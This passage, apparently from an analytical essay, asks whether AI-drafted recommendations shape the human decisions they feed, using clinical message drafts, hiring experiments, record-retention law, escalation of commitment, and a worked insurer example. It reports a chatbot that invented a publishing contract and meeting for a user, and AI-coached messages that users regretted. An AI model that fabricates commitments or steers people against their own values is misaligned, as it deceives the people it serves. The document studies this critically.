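| | Started blank | Started from the draft, kept under a tenth | Started from the draft, kept a tenth or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 390 | 302 | 227 |
| Median time before starting to write | 34 s | 54 s | 53 s |
| Median writing time | 88 s | 100 s | 74 s |
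| Median total time | 157 s | 171 s | 153 s |
| Median word overlap with the draft (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

The overlap scores suggest that the one-tenth cut-off misses some borrowing. Replies in the middle column counted as having discarded the draft, but they still shared far more words with it than replies started from a blank page.

One draft advised a patient who had recently had norovirus to wait three weeks after the symptoms before sending in a stool sample. The clinician changed this to four weeks and added what would happen if the result was high. This example suggests that clinicians revise drafts, much as defenders of drafting say they do.

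American hospitals report even lower use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists live pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In one of these pilots, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that use at a New York health system rose from 12% to 20% after staff improved the AI's instructions, as you would expect if clinicians were judging the drafts on their merits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in live pilots almost always needed to edit drafts before sending them.

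Most of these pilots used GPT-4, which is now old, and clinicians might keep more of what a current model writes. But the drafts still have faults. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026) and found that AI replies often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details (Shryock, *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*).

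### What a rejected draft still changes

Low use of the drafts doesn't prove that they had little influence. The Dutch clinicians saw the draft before deciding to start from a blank reply, so even in those 390 replies, a doctor could have taken the draft's advice and put it in their own words.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison, because 70 of its 122 California doctors never had the drafting tool. The other 52 had volunteered for it, and the researchers switched it on for a random half of them three weeks before the rest. The study examined 10,679 replies by the 122 doctors.

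With the tool on, doctors spent 21.8% longer reading before they began to reply, and their replies were 17.9% longer. Their writing time did not change significantly. These averages cover all replies, whether or not the doctor used the draft, so the drafts seem to have changed what patients received. Some of the extra length may come from a sign-off and an AI disclosure that the system automatically added to replies that started from a draft.

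Length doesn't measure medical content, and the three examples that Tai-Seale and colleagues print suggest that doctors kept control of that content, though three are too few to show how often this happens. A draft to a patient with elbow pain raised the possibility of an x-ray or physical therapy. The doctor kept only its opening sentence about the patient's knee, wrote that an x-ray was unlikely to show much, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. Another doctor kept a draft's pleasantries about a holiday in Thailand but questioned a drug's dose instead of offering to prescribe it, as the draft had.

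### Errors in dictated notes

Doctors also review the drafts of their clinical notes that software produces from dictation or a recording of the appointment. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Readers who are supposed to correct a draft can evidently fix many of its errors.

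A doctor who dictated a note can more easily spot errors in the draft because they already know what it should contain. In one test that O'Kane and colleagues describe, software changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist who had just given the instruction would probably notice. But a claims handler who opens the agent's draft before the medical reports has no version of their own to compare it with.

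The reviewers did not catch every error. O'Kane and colleagues report that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Omissions were also more common than inventions in notes that AI drafted from recorded appointments. They affected 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, while 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were invented. In simulations, errors serious enough to affect care persisted.

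Missing an error in a drafted message can have serious consequences. In one simulation in Hu and colleagues' review, six radiation oncologists answered 100 invented patient messages, with and without drafts from GPT-4. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The doctors' replies also became more alike when they used the drafts, which may improve consistency but leaves fewer independent opinions to catch a shared mistake.

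### Choosing between equal candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiring experiment in which people followed recommendations far more closely. The 528 online participants chose three of five candidates to interview for a job, with four minutes to read the applications. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other racial group. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

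Each participant chose once without AI and then three times with recommendations, which the researchers had written to favour one group to different degrees. The table shows how often participants picked more White candidates than non-White ones.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Favoured White candidates about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
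| Always favoured White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Favoured non-White candidates about three-quarters of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant preference for either group without biased recommendations. When the AI moderately preferred one group, they reproduced its preference almost exactly. When its preference was absolute, they followed it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs.

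Even among participants who called the AI's recommendations poor, the chance of favouring White candidates for a high-status job fell by almost 45 percentage points when the AI always favoured the other group. The recommendations seem to have changed these participants' choices without persuading them. But this result comes from an exploratory analysis, and participants rated the recommendations only at the end, after seeing three different kinds. Some may have followed the advice at the time and thought less of it later.

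The 90% figure comes from choices among four equally good candidates, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse person, and a participant who used it to break a tie made no mistake visible in any single choice. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which any extra penalty above zero decides the choice when p = 1/2. The experiment therefore shows that recommendations settle ties, and that biased ones can add up to discrimination over many decisions. It doesn't show that recruiters would pass over a plainly better candidate nine times out of ten.

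Wilson said that people accepted the AI's bias unless it was obvious, according to HR Dive. Participants departed significantly from the AI's recommendations only when it always favoured one group. But in that case, careless choices can only show up as departures, so the result may not mean that anyone noticed the bias.

### Effort and visible errors

Neither the patient messages nor the hiring task had a default in the strict sense, since the Dutch clinicians had to press one of two buttons and the hiring participants had to select three people themselves. How hard it is to reject a recommendation and how likely people are to see what is wrong with it explain the difference between low use and 90% agreement better than a pre-filled form alone would.

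| | What rejecting the draft took | How visible its faults were | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient messages | A blank page, with about the same total time | Often visible to a doctor who knows the patient | Doctors discarded or rewrote most drafts |
| Dictated notes | Correcting a word or a sentence | Wrong words visible, omissions less so | Review removed most serious errors |
| Hiring | Comparing similar candidates within four minutes | Invisible in any one choice | Up to 90% agreement |

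The Dutch timings support the first explanation. Clinicians who started from scratch took a median total of 157 seconds, against 153 for those who kept a good part of the draft, so keeping a draft they disliked would have saved them almost no time. With a faster tool, rejecting the draft would take relatively longer. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message in another study, but notes that time spent reviewing drafts may offset it.

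Differences between departments are harder to explain. The AI had the same instructions in every Dutch department, yet neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21% of the time. The drafts may have suited neurology better, or the oncologists may have found more to object to. The three settings also differ in other ways. Doctors are accountable for what they send to their patients, while the online participants faced no consequences for whom they picked. No experiment described here varied effort and visibility separately while holding the rest constant.

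In the claims office, the two conditions could easily both be bad. The handler can approve £30,000 with one click, but would notice the double counting only by adding up the invoices. The insurer can change the first condition by leaving the settlement field blank, so that the handler has to type the draft's figure just as they would any other. The second condition depends on the error, since a handler will soon notice that the claimant's name is wrong but might miss that a policy exclusion has been left out.

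Blanking the field could also undo part of the draft's effect. If the handler still believes £20,000 is right and was only avoiding the work of changing the form, removing the £30,000 before the decision removes the reason to approve it. In this respect a default is easier to reverse than an anchor, because the handler's own judgement hasn't changed. But the handler has to be asked again before the claimant receives the offer, because after that the handler's opinion no longer affects what the insurer pays.

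## What a draft leaves on record

The insurer could clear the settlement field and delete the £30,000 draft before the handler approves anything. But other copies often remain, and in some circumstances the law forbids the insurer from deleting even the original. Premise 2 of the argument that drafts are harmless depends on deletion getting rid of the draft.

### Copies outside the folder

By the time the handler opens it, the draft may exist in several places. If the document system has version history, text that someone removes today is still in yesterday's version. An email telling the handler that the draft is ready may quote its first lines. The agent's log may contain the whole text, because the tool call that saved the draft had to include it. Rewinding the agent may not clear that log, as with L3M.

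A copy in another agent's stored memory is harder to find. Suppose a second agent summarises the day's claims each night and saves the note "back injury, two months off work, about £30,000". The note doesn't mention the draft, so a search for the draft's title won't find it. Next month the second agent may still use the figure as a guide to similar claims.

The company that supplies the model may also have a copy. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company normally removes deleted ChatGPT conversations, and the text business customers send and receive through its API, within 30 days. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright lawsuit ordered it to keep them. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the judge wanted to know whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the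 evidence of infringement.

If a firm with no connection to the lawsuit deleted a draft in June 2025, a copy could therefore remain on OpenAI's servers. The order did not affect customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. It stopped applying to new data on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI said in October that it still held some data from April to September.

### When a lawsuit is likely

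Suppose the insurer offers £20,000 and the claimant's lawyer threatens to sue. In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee litigation. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), an article in the law journal *Judicature*, quotes a well-known ruling that a party must then suspend routine deletion and put a "litigation hold" on relevant documents. A draft that recommended £30,000 would probably be relevant.

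Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may respond to the loss of electronic evidence only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court may presume that the evidence was unfavourable or decide the case against that party. In *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, a court imposed a $3 million penalty after a senior executive deleted a large amount of email in bad faith.

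Routine deletion is much safer. In *Barnett v. Deere*, the court refused to find bad faith where a company had destroyed documents under an ordinary retention policy. An insurer that deletes unused drafts every month, and stops when a dispute looks likely, should face little risk under this rule.

Deleting a draft may not keep its contents out of court. In *Shaffer v. Gaither*, witnesses had read text messages that later disappeared, and the court decided to let them testify about the messages and leave the jury to judge whether to believe them. A handler who has read the £30,000 draft could testify in the same way. But courts don't always allow such testimony. In *Cahill v. Dart*, the court barred a party from describing what had been on a missing piece of video.

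### Drafts in government offices

US federal agencies must keep some documents whether or not anyone is likely to sue. *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an agency to keep a preliminary draft if someone circulated it or made it available to employees other than its creator for an official purpose, such as comment or approval, and the draft contains unique information that helps to explain what the agency decided or did.

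The first condition depends on who has had access to the draft, and it is awkward to apply to an AI agent. If the official who asked for the draft counts as its creator, and nobody else has access, the agency doesn't have to keep it under this rule. If the agent counts as the creator, making the draft available to that official could be enough to meet the condition. *Can You Undo It?* had a similar problem deciding who counts as an outside party.

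Many drafts meet neither condition. The regulations advise agencies to purge non-record material once they no longer need it, and to treat doubtful cases as records. *Reference Guide Working Papers*, from the US Defense Department's Washington Headquarters Services, gives drafts of routine memos as an example of papers that the official record doesn't need. It adds that some drafts belong in the record because, without them, an agency's files may explain its policies poorly.

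An agency that has to keep a draft doesn't necessarily have to publish it. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public access to federal records, but the deliberative process privilege lets agencies withhold documents officials wrote while still making a decision. The US Supreme Court's *United States Fish and Wildlife Service et al. v. Sierra Club, Inc* (2021) shows how far this protection goes.

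The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was planning a rule on industrial cooling systems, which can trap and kill fish. It first had to consult two wildlife agencies, whose official opinion could force it to change or drop the rule. In drafts finished in December 2013, staff at both agencies concluded that the rule was likely to jeopardize protected species. Their superiors shelved the drafts and kept talking to the EPA, which changed the rule significantly. The agencies then approved the new version. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked to see the shelved drafts.

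The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the privilege covered the drafts. The Sierra Club had argued that they were in effect final, because the EPA revised its rule once it knew that an unfavourable opinion was coming. The majority accepted that a draft might prompt an agency to change course, but replied that almost any email could do the same. The test was whether the agencies had treated the drafts as final. An agency can't get the protection just by writing "draft" on a decision it has already made. The lower court still had to consider whether the agencies could release parts of these documents.

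Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought that such a draft, once an agency completes it for the EPA, serves much the same function as a final opinion. He cited a brief reporting that the Fish and Wildlife Service had issued only two final opinions finding jeopardy in 6,829 formal consultations between 2008 and 2015. So few findings would fit his view that agencies change their plans at the draft stage, but they would also be expected if most of the plans were harmless to begin with.

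The ruling therefore doesn't support the idea that a draft changes only a file. The majority protected these drafts despite their possible influence, so that officials would feel free to advise each other frankly. That reason applies less clearly to text an AI agent writes, although it still applies to the comments officials add.

### California's police reports

Some police forces use software that drafts an officer's report from body-camera recordings. California's SB 524, a law about these drafts, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* is narrower than a general duty to keep drafts.

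| Item | What the police agency must do |
|---|---|
| The first draft, if AI alone produced it | Keep it for as long as the official report |
| Later drafts | Nothing under this law |
| The name of the person who used the AI | Keep it in an audit trail for as long as the official report |
| Any video and audio used to create the report | Identify it in the same audit trail |
| What the officer remembered before reading the draft | Nothing under this law |

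The finished report must also name the AI program and carry the officer's signature, confirming that the officer has reviewed it and that its facts are true. Only the official report counts as the officer's statement, so if the officer deletes a sentence from the AI's draft, a lawyer presumably can't treat that sentence as something the officer said.

The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill. The association's director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth" even when they contain errors. The Assembly narrowed the audit trail during the bill's passage, according to the California Legislature's *Law enforcement agencies* (2025). The final law covers software that works from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot may fall outside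 it.

Anyone who obtains both the first draft and the official report can see what the officer changed. The draft's influence on the officer is harder to see. Suppose the draft includes a statement that a suspect reached for his waistband, and the officer leaves it in. Nothing in the file shows whether the officer remembered the movement or accepted it after reading about it. The video may settle what happened, but it doesn't show what the officer would have written without the draft.

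### What a reader can no longer deny

Reading a draft can also change someone's legal position without changing their mind. Suppose an agent at a heater importer reviews customer complaints and drafts a memo warning that a valve may fail. An engineer reads the memo, and a manager withdraws it the next day. Even if the engineer disagrees with the memo, neither the engineer nor the company can truthfully say that no one warned them about the valve.

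US product safety law requires importers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a seriously hazardous defect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Imputed knowledge* (1978), the CPSC treats a firm as having that information once it reaches an employee who should be able to appreciate its significance. The 2005 edition of the Code says the information should take at most five days to reach the chief executive in ordinary circumstances.

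If the memo contains enough to require a report, the importer has that information from the day the engineer receives it, and withdrawing the memo doesn't change that date. Leaving the agent's memos unread would be a poor defence, because the CPSC also assumes a firm knows what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care.

The reason for the withdrawal still matters. If tests show that the valve is sound, everything the importer knows, taken together, may no longer point to a defect. The importer learns nothing new about the valve if the manager just found the wording alarming.

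Charley Loh and Simon Chu, who ran companies in California that imported dehumidifiers from the Chinese manufacturer Gree, went to trial over what they knew about the risk of the machines catching fire. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*, they had received several reports of the danger by September 2012 but kept the defects from the Consumer Product Safety Commission for at least six months while they went on selling the machines.

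Internal documents helped prove what two executives, Chu and Loh, knew. The US Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) lists among the trial evidence an outside laboratory's report confirming the hazard, their own lawyer's warning that they had to report it, and company slides about a meeting at which they had agreed to delay. In 2023 a jury convicted both men of conspiracy and of knowingly and wilfully failing to report. The judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40. Both appealed, according to Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

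Customers and insurance companies were also reporting fires, so the case didn't rest on a single document. The executives' offence was hiding a danger they knew about, not reading the laboratory's report. If someone acts on a warning, the same kind of record could help show that they behaved responsibly.

### Who gets the blame

A written recommendation can make disagreement risky even when nobody has hidden anything. Suppose the handler rejects the £30,000 draft and offers £20,000, and a court later awards the claimant £30,000. The file shows that the handler had the right figure and rejected it. Now suppose the handler approves £30,000 for a claim worth £20,000. The file shows that the handler followed the recommendation, so the handler can share the blame with whoever chose the agent and whoever approved its use. Both errors are £10,000, but the handler who overrode the draft is easier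 to blame.

The insurer's own checks may make this worse. If managers review only the cases in which a handler departed from the draft, they will catch bad overrides but miss bad approvals. Handlers who notice this have a reason to approve figures they doubt, which could be one source of the extra penalty for overriding in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

It is uncertain how strong the effect is in real offices. The dehumidifier case shows that ignored warnings can count heavily against people, but those executives concealed a danger for months, while the handler honestly disagreed about a number. The case also doesn't show that people who follow bad advice escape blame. Under SB 524, a police officer has signed to confirm that the facts are true, so the officer can't escape blame simply by pointing to the AI's draft. A good written reason can also protect someone who overrides a recommendation.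 For example, "The agent counted the lost wages twice" is a better defence than an approval with no comment.

### How records help to undo harm

Many drafts sit in an archive and nobody opens them again. They may still raise privacy concerns, since a claim file contains medical details, but they have no further influence on anyone's judgement. When something goes wrong, the archive may be the only way to find out what happened.

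Britain's Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches, for dishonesty when its Horizon accounting software showed money missing. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered the cases of 42 sub-postmasters prosecuted between 2003 and 2013 and quashed 39 of the convictions. According to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office disclosure lessons from a national scandal* (2024), the Post Office had failed to disclose that faults in Horizon could cause miscalculations.

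The Post Office's lawyers gave it written advice about defects in Horizon. In the Post Office Inquiry's *Disclosure The Duty To Record and Retain Material*, a lawyer recalls advising the Post Office in July 2013 to collect every known Horizon defect and complaint in one place. The Inquiry's *Disclosure note in relation to the context for 'The Clarke Advice'* records further advice that defendants had to be told about the bugs where the legal test for disclosure was met. Outsiders can use such papers to establish what an organisation knew and when, provided the organisation has kept them.

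The court could overturn the convictions but not give back the years people had spent in prison, and four of those prosecuted had taken their own lives. Records are more useful when someone consults them early. If the insurer discovers its agent has been counting losses twice, it can search the saved drafts for the same mistake, list the affected claims and reopen them. Without the drafts, it would have to rework every claim from the original papers, which would take longer and cost more.

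## How plans built on a draft raise the cost of going back

How much it costs the insurer to reopen a claim depends on what people have done since they read the draft.

### From reading to paying

Suppose the handler reads the £30,000 draft on Monday and forwards it to the finance team with a note that it looks about right. On Tuesday, finance sets aside £30,000 for the claim. The handler's manager sees that the claim is nearly settled and cancels an independent medical examination. The clinic gives the appointment to someone else. A week later the handler makes the offer, the claimant accepts it and the insurer pays.

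| Step | What would restore the earlier position | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| The handler reads the draft | A fresh valuation, if any competent handler's figure will do | A colleague who hasn't seen the draft |
| The handler forwards it | A correction to everyone who received it, directly or second-hand | The handler, for the recipients the handler knows about |
| Others plan around it | A new reserve and a new examination date | Finance and the manager, each for their own plan |
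| An alternative lapses | Another early appointment, if there is one | The clinic |
| The insurer pays | Repayment of the excess | The claimant, or a court that orders it |

Deleting the draft does none of this. Finance's budget contains only the number, so it would stay at £30,000 even if every copy of the draft were deleted. The manager can reverse the decision to cancel the examination at any time, but that doesn't bring back the appointment. By the end, the insurer depends on a claimant who has a £10,000 incentive to refuse.

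Large public projects go through the same steps. Delaware Public Media interviewed Sleesman, who studies why people persist with failing projects, about California's high-speed railway. Its projected cost has reportedly more than tripled since voters approved it. Sleesman said the state couldn't really stop now, because people and businesses had already moved and thousands of construction workers had started. Some of that is a good reason to continue, since moving the businesses back would be a new expense. But the money already spent on construction is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect the decision, because the state can't recover it either way.

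People can also build plans on text that commits nobody. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time and discussed them with a chatbot. Over several months, the chatbot proposed a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and named a place in his town where he could meet an agent to sign it. He prepared carefully for the meeting, but it never happened. He had no contract to cancel and could have deleted the chat in seconds, but he couldn't get the months back. He printed more than 500 pages of the chat and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

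### What a month does to the sum

Suppose that acting on a draft gains the insurer 10 units in saved time, whether or not the draft is right, and that there is a 30% chance that it is wrong. Reversing a mistake costs 2 on the first day. A month later, when finance, the clinic and the claimant are all involved, it costs 40. The expected cost of reversal is

first day: 0.3 × 2 = 0.6

a month later: 0.3 × 40 = 12

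If the insurer finds its mistakes on the first day, acting on a draft is worth 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 on average. If it finds them after a month, the average falls to 10 − 12 = −2, even with drafts of the same quality.

The insurer doesn't have to find every mistake immediately. If it finds a share q of them on the first day and the rest a month later, the expected cost is

0.3 × (2q + 40(1 − q)) = 12 − 11.4q

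This is below 10 when q is more than about 18%, so with these numbers, acting on drafts is worthwhile even if the first-day check catches only one mistake in five.

The expected cost is 12 only if the insurer always reverses a mistake. If living with the mistake costs only 25, the insurer will leave it in place rather than pay 40 to reverse it, and the expected cost is 0.3 × 25 = 7.5. A high cost of reversal may therefore never appear in the accounts, because the insurer never pays it and the claim stays wrong.

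### The value of waiting for a letter

Even this calculation can leave out the value of being able to choose differently later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions about the environment. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) summarises their result as showing that, when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, remaining able to change the choice once new information arrives has value. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. Claude Henry, a French economist, published a similar result in the same year.

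Suppose the chance of a mistake is only 20%, but the insurer finds one only after a month. Acting today is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2. This is more than zero, so an insurer choosing only between acting on the draft and dropping it will act.

Suppose that a letter from the hospital, due next week, will show whether the draft is right. An insurer that waits for the letter can act in the 80% of cases where the draft is right and has nothing to reverse in the others. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the insurer waited a week and then acted without reading the letter, the expected value would still be only 2. The quasi-option value is the difference, 8 − 2 = 6. The insurer should wait unless the delay reduces the value by more than 6, which it might if the claimant urgently needs the money.

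Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. They compared an irreversible commitment to using up a financial option, such as the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. An investor who commits gives up the chance to wait and learn more, so a sensible one wants more than a slightly positive expected return first. The comparison works only if the outcome is uncertain and the investor can choose when to act. If the claimant's offer expires today, or no letter is coming, the insurer gains nothing by waiting.

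Li argues that AI systems designed to maximise expected value will tend to commit too early because they treat a decision as a one-off calculation. That claim is too broad, since the 8 in this example is also an expected value. The mistake is leaving "wait" off the list of choices, which is more likely when a draft says only "settle for £30,000". In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people who could see an AI's answer rarely said "I don't know". A handler who would have said that without the draft would also have waited for the letter.

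### Sticking with a plan that someone else wrote

Apart from the real difficulties of going back described so far, people may persist with a failing plan because they have already invested in it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

The classic experiment is Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), in which 240 undergraduates made imaginary financial decisions for a company. Some chose which of two divisions to fund, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told them how the division had performed and asked them to invest again. Those who had chosen the division themselves and seen it fail invested the most in it. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people invest more in the hope of proving their original choice right.

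If that explanation is correct, a handler should find it easier to abandon an agent's recommendation than their own. But the evidence for it is mixed. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 people, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found that people who had invested more at first were less likely to continue when they were paid according to their choices. They found the usual bias when the decisions were imaginary.

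In a 2012 meta-analysis discussed in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), Sleesman and colleagues asked whether people stay with their own choices merely because they preferred those options from the start. They concluded that this effect was too small to explain the influence of responsibility. However, they found no more escalation in studies where participants made the first decision themselves than in studies that assigned one to them. Responsibility may matter less than Staw thought, or telling people that a decision is theirs may be enough to make them escalate. In the second case, putting the handler's name on the agent's draft could make the handler defend it.

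*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* also reports an experiment in which 49 people played a simplified form of poker for real money. After an initial bet, they decided whether to pay to continue with the hand. In some rounds they had made the initial bet themselves. In others, a computer adviser called "Maximize" had made it because the odds were good, or one called "Random" had made it regardless of the cards. At the same odds, participants were most likely to continue after their own bet, less likely after Maximize's and least likely after Random's.

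This fits the idea that people are less attached to a computer's decision than to their own. But the advisers placed their bets without asking, so the experiment is closer to using an agent that acts alone than one that writes drafts. A handler who approves a draft has made a decision, and may feel as responsible for it as for a figure they worked out themselves.

The players also made the opposite mistake, often giving up on hands when the chance of losing was below two-thirds and continuing was the better choice. A handler who drops a sound settlement at the first doubt makes the same mistake.

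People can also stick with a plan because of what others have invested in it. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* describes eight experiments in which 6,076 participants changed their choices because of someone else's investments. In four preregistered experiments with 1,481 people, De Mattei and Michael found that another person's effort could increase persistence even more than one's own. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) asked 55 students to take over a company from a man whose chosen division had done badly. Those who had imagined his thoughts and feelings put more money into that division than those who had tried to be objective.

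A handler has less reason to feel loyal to an AI agent. In the doctoral thesis *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity*, Mattei (2026) argues that people persist largely to protect their reputations and relationships, and that escalation fades when they have no audience and no obligations. Nobody is disappointed if the handler rejects a new draft on Monday morning. By Wednesday, rejecting it would waste the work colleagues in finance have put into the budget, and the handler would have to admit the mistake in front of them. The handler might also lose some trust, since Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) found in *Staying the Course* that people trust decision-makers more when they stay committed.

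So escalation is probably weak when only one person has read a draft, and stronger once colleagues have worked on it. This is an inference, because none of these researchers tested AI-written proposals. A common remedy for escalation is to give the next decision to someone new. Gunia and colleagues suggest choosing a person with little connection to the first decision-maker, which may be hard to arrange in a small claims office.

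### Messages that people sent and regretted

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for real-life cases where people had acted on an AI's words against their own values. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service.

In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent romantic interests, ex-partners and relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately. Some felt the message "wasn't me", and others wished they had trusted their own instincts. Some messages made a conflict worse or led the recipient to block the sender. The senders could have edited or deleted the draft before sending it, but afterwards they could only apologise or explain.

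Such cases were rare. Claude found signs that someone had acted against their own values in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%). Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because they could count only people who revealed it in the same conversation. Someone who sent a message, regretted it and never came back would not be counted. But people also regret messages they wrote without help, and the study had no comparison group to measure how often, so the figure doesn't show how much regret the AI caused.

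The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to be handing important decisions to the AI, and well below-average ratings to those in which they had already acted against their values. This fits the idea that a script seems helpful until someone uses it. But Claude identified the latter conversations partly by users' expressions of regret, so their low ratings are not surprising.

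### A direction that nobody chose

In some of the conversations, the AI wrote romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The user could have rejected any of these messages, but rejecting a later one doesn't change the impression the other person has formed from the earlier ones.

Sharma and colleagues argue that such effects compound, because someone who acts on a distorted judgement then has to deal with the resulting situation. They did not test this, since they looked at each conversation separately.

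A numerical example shows how small changes could add up at the insurer. Suppose its handlers use a guide figure of £20,000 for a common back injury, and the agent's drafts run 2% above the guide. Nobody objects to an extra £400. The handlers approve the drafts, and each quarter the insurer updates the guide to match its recent settlements. After three years, or 12 updates, the guide is

£20,000 × 1.02¹² ≈ £25,400

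Withdrawing the latest quarter's drafts would lower the guide by only about £500. To get back to £20,000, the insurer would have to work out what the guide would have been without any of the drafts, but by then all its own recent settlements would reflect them. If handlers moved only halfway towards each draft, the guide would still reach about £22,500.

A series of drafts can also settle a question without anyone deciding it. Suppose that on Monday the agent writes a summary treating the claimant's two months off work as undisputed. On Tuesday it drafts a letter to the employer, requesting payslips but not the date the claimant returned. On Wednesday it recommends a settlement that includes two months' wages. The handler could have changed any of these documents, but never chose to accept the two months. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's word "drifting" for entering a future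 this way, through inertia or procedural momentum.

The errors in many small drafts can largely cancel out, though, as they do if half the drafts are 2% too high and half are 2% too low. Each new draft also gives the handler another chance to notice a mistake. The danger is greatest when the drafts share an error and each one builds on the last, as happens when the insurer updates its guide from its own settlements.

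### Commitments that stay cheap to cancel

Many plans are still easy to change after a month. Finance can reduce the £30,000 reserve with one entry, as long as nobody has spent the money or relied on the figure elsewhere. If a draft leads the manager to book a medical examination with free cancellation, the cost of going back may stay at 2 until shortly before the appointment. In that case, acting on the draft is still worth 9.4, whenever the insurer finds the mistake.

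Most AI use also seems to carry little of the risk that Sharma and colleagues describe. About 40% of the conversations in their main sample were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those showed a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A programmer who dislikes last month's change can often restore the older version, unless customers have since come to depend on the new one.

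Planning can help people find a mistake. If finance matches each invoice to a payment before setting money aside, it will probably notice that the agent counted a loss twice. The handler who forwarded the draft on Monday would then hear about the error on Tuesday, while it is still easy to correct.

Even a commitment that is hard to undo may have little to do with the draft. If the handler had worked alone and counted the same loss twice, finance would still have set aside the £30,000 and the clinic would still have given away the appointment. Or suppose a firm has to leave its office by June because its landlord has told it to, and after an agent drafts a plan for the move, the firm signs a five-year lease on the only suitable office in town. The lease is very hard to get out of, but the firm would have signed it without the draft.

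## When advice counts as a decision

The agent only wrote a recommendation, and people took every step between the draft and the payment into the claimant's bank account. Premise 3, that the reader is free to reject the draft, relies on this division between advising and acting.

AI safety researchers argued about whether separating advice from decisions makes a powerful system safe long before insurers could buy AI agents. European judges and regulators have since faced a more practical version of the question, about people who lose a loan or a benefit because of a score.

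### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building advanced AI as a "tool" that advises people and leaves the acting to them. He was criticising the institute, which worked on the dangers of AI far more intelligent than humans. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

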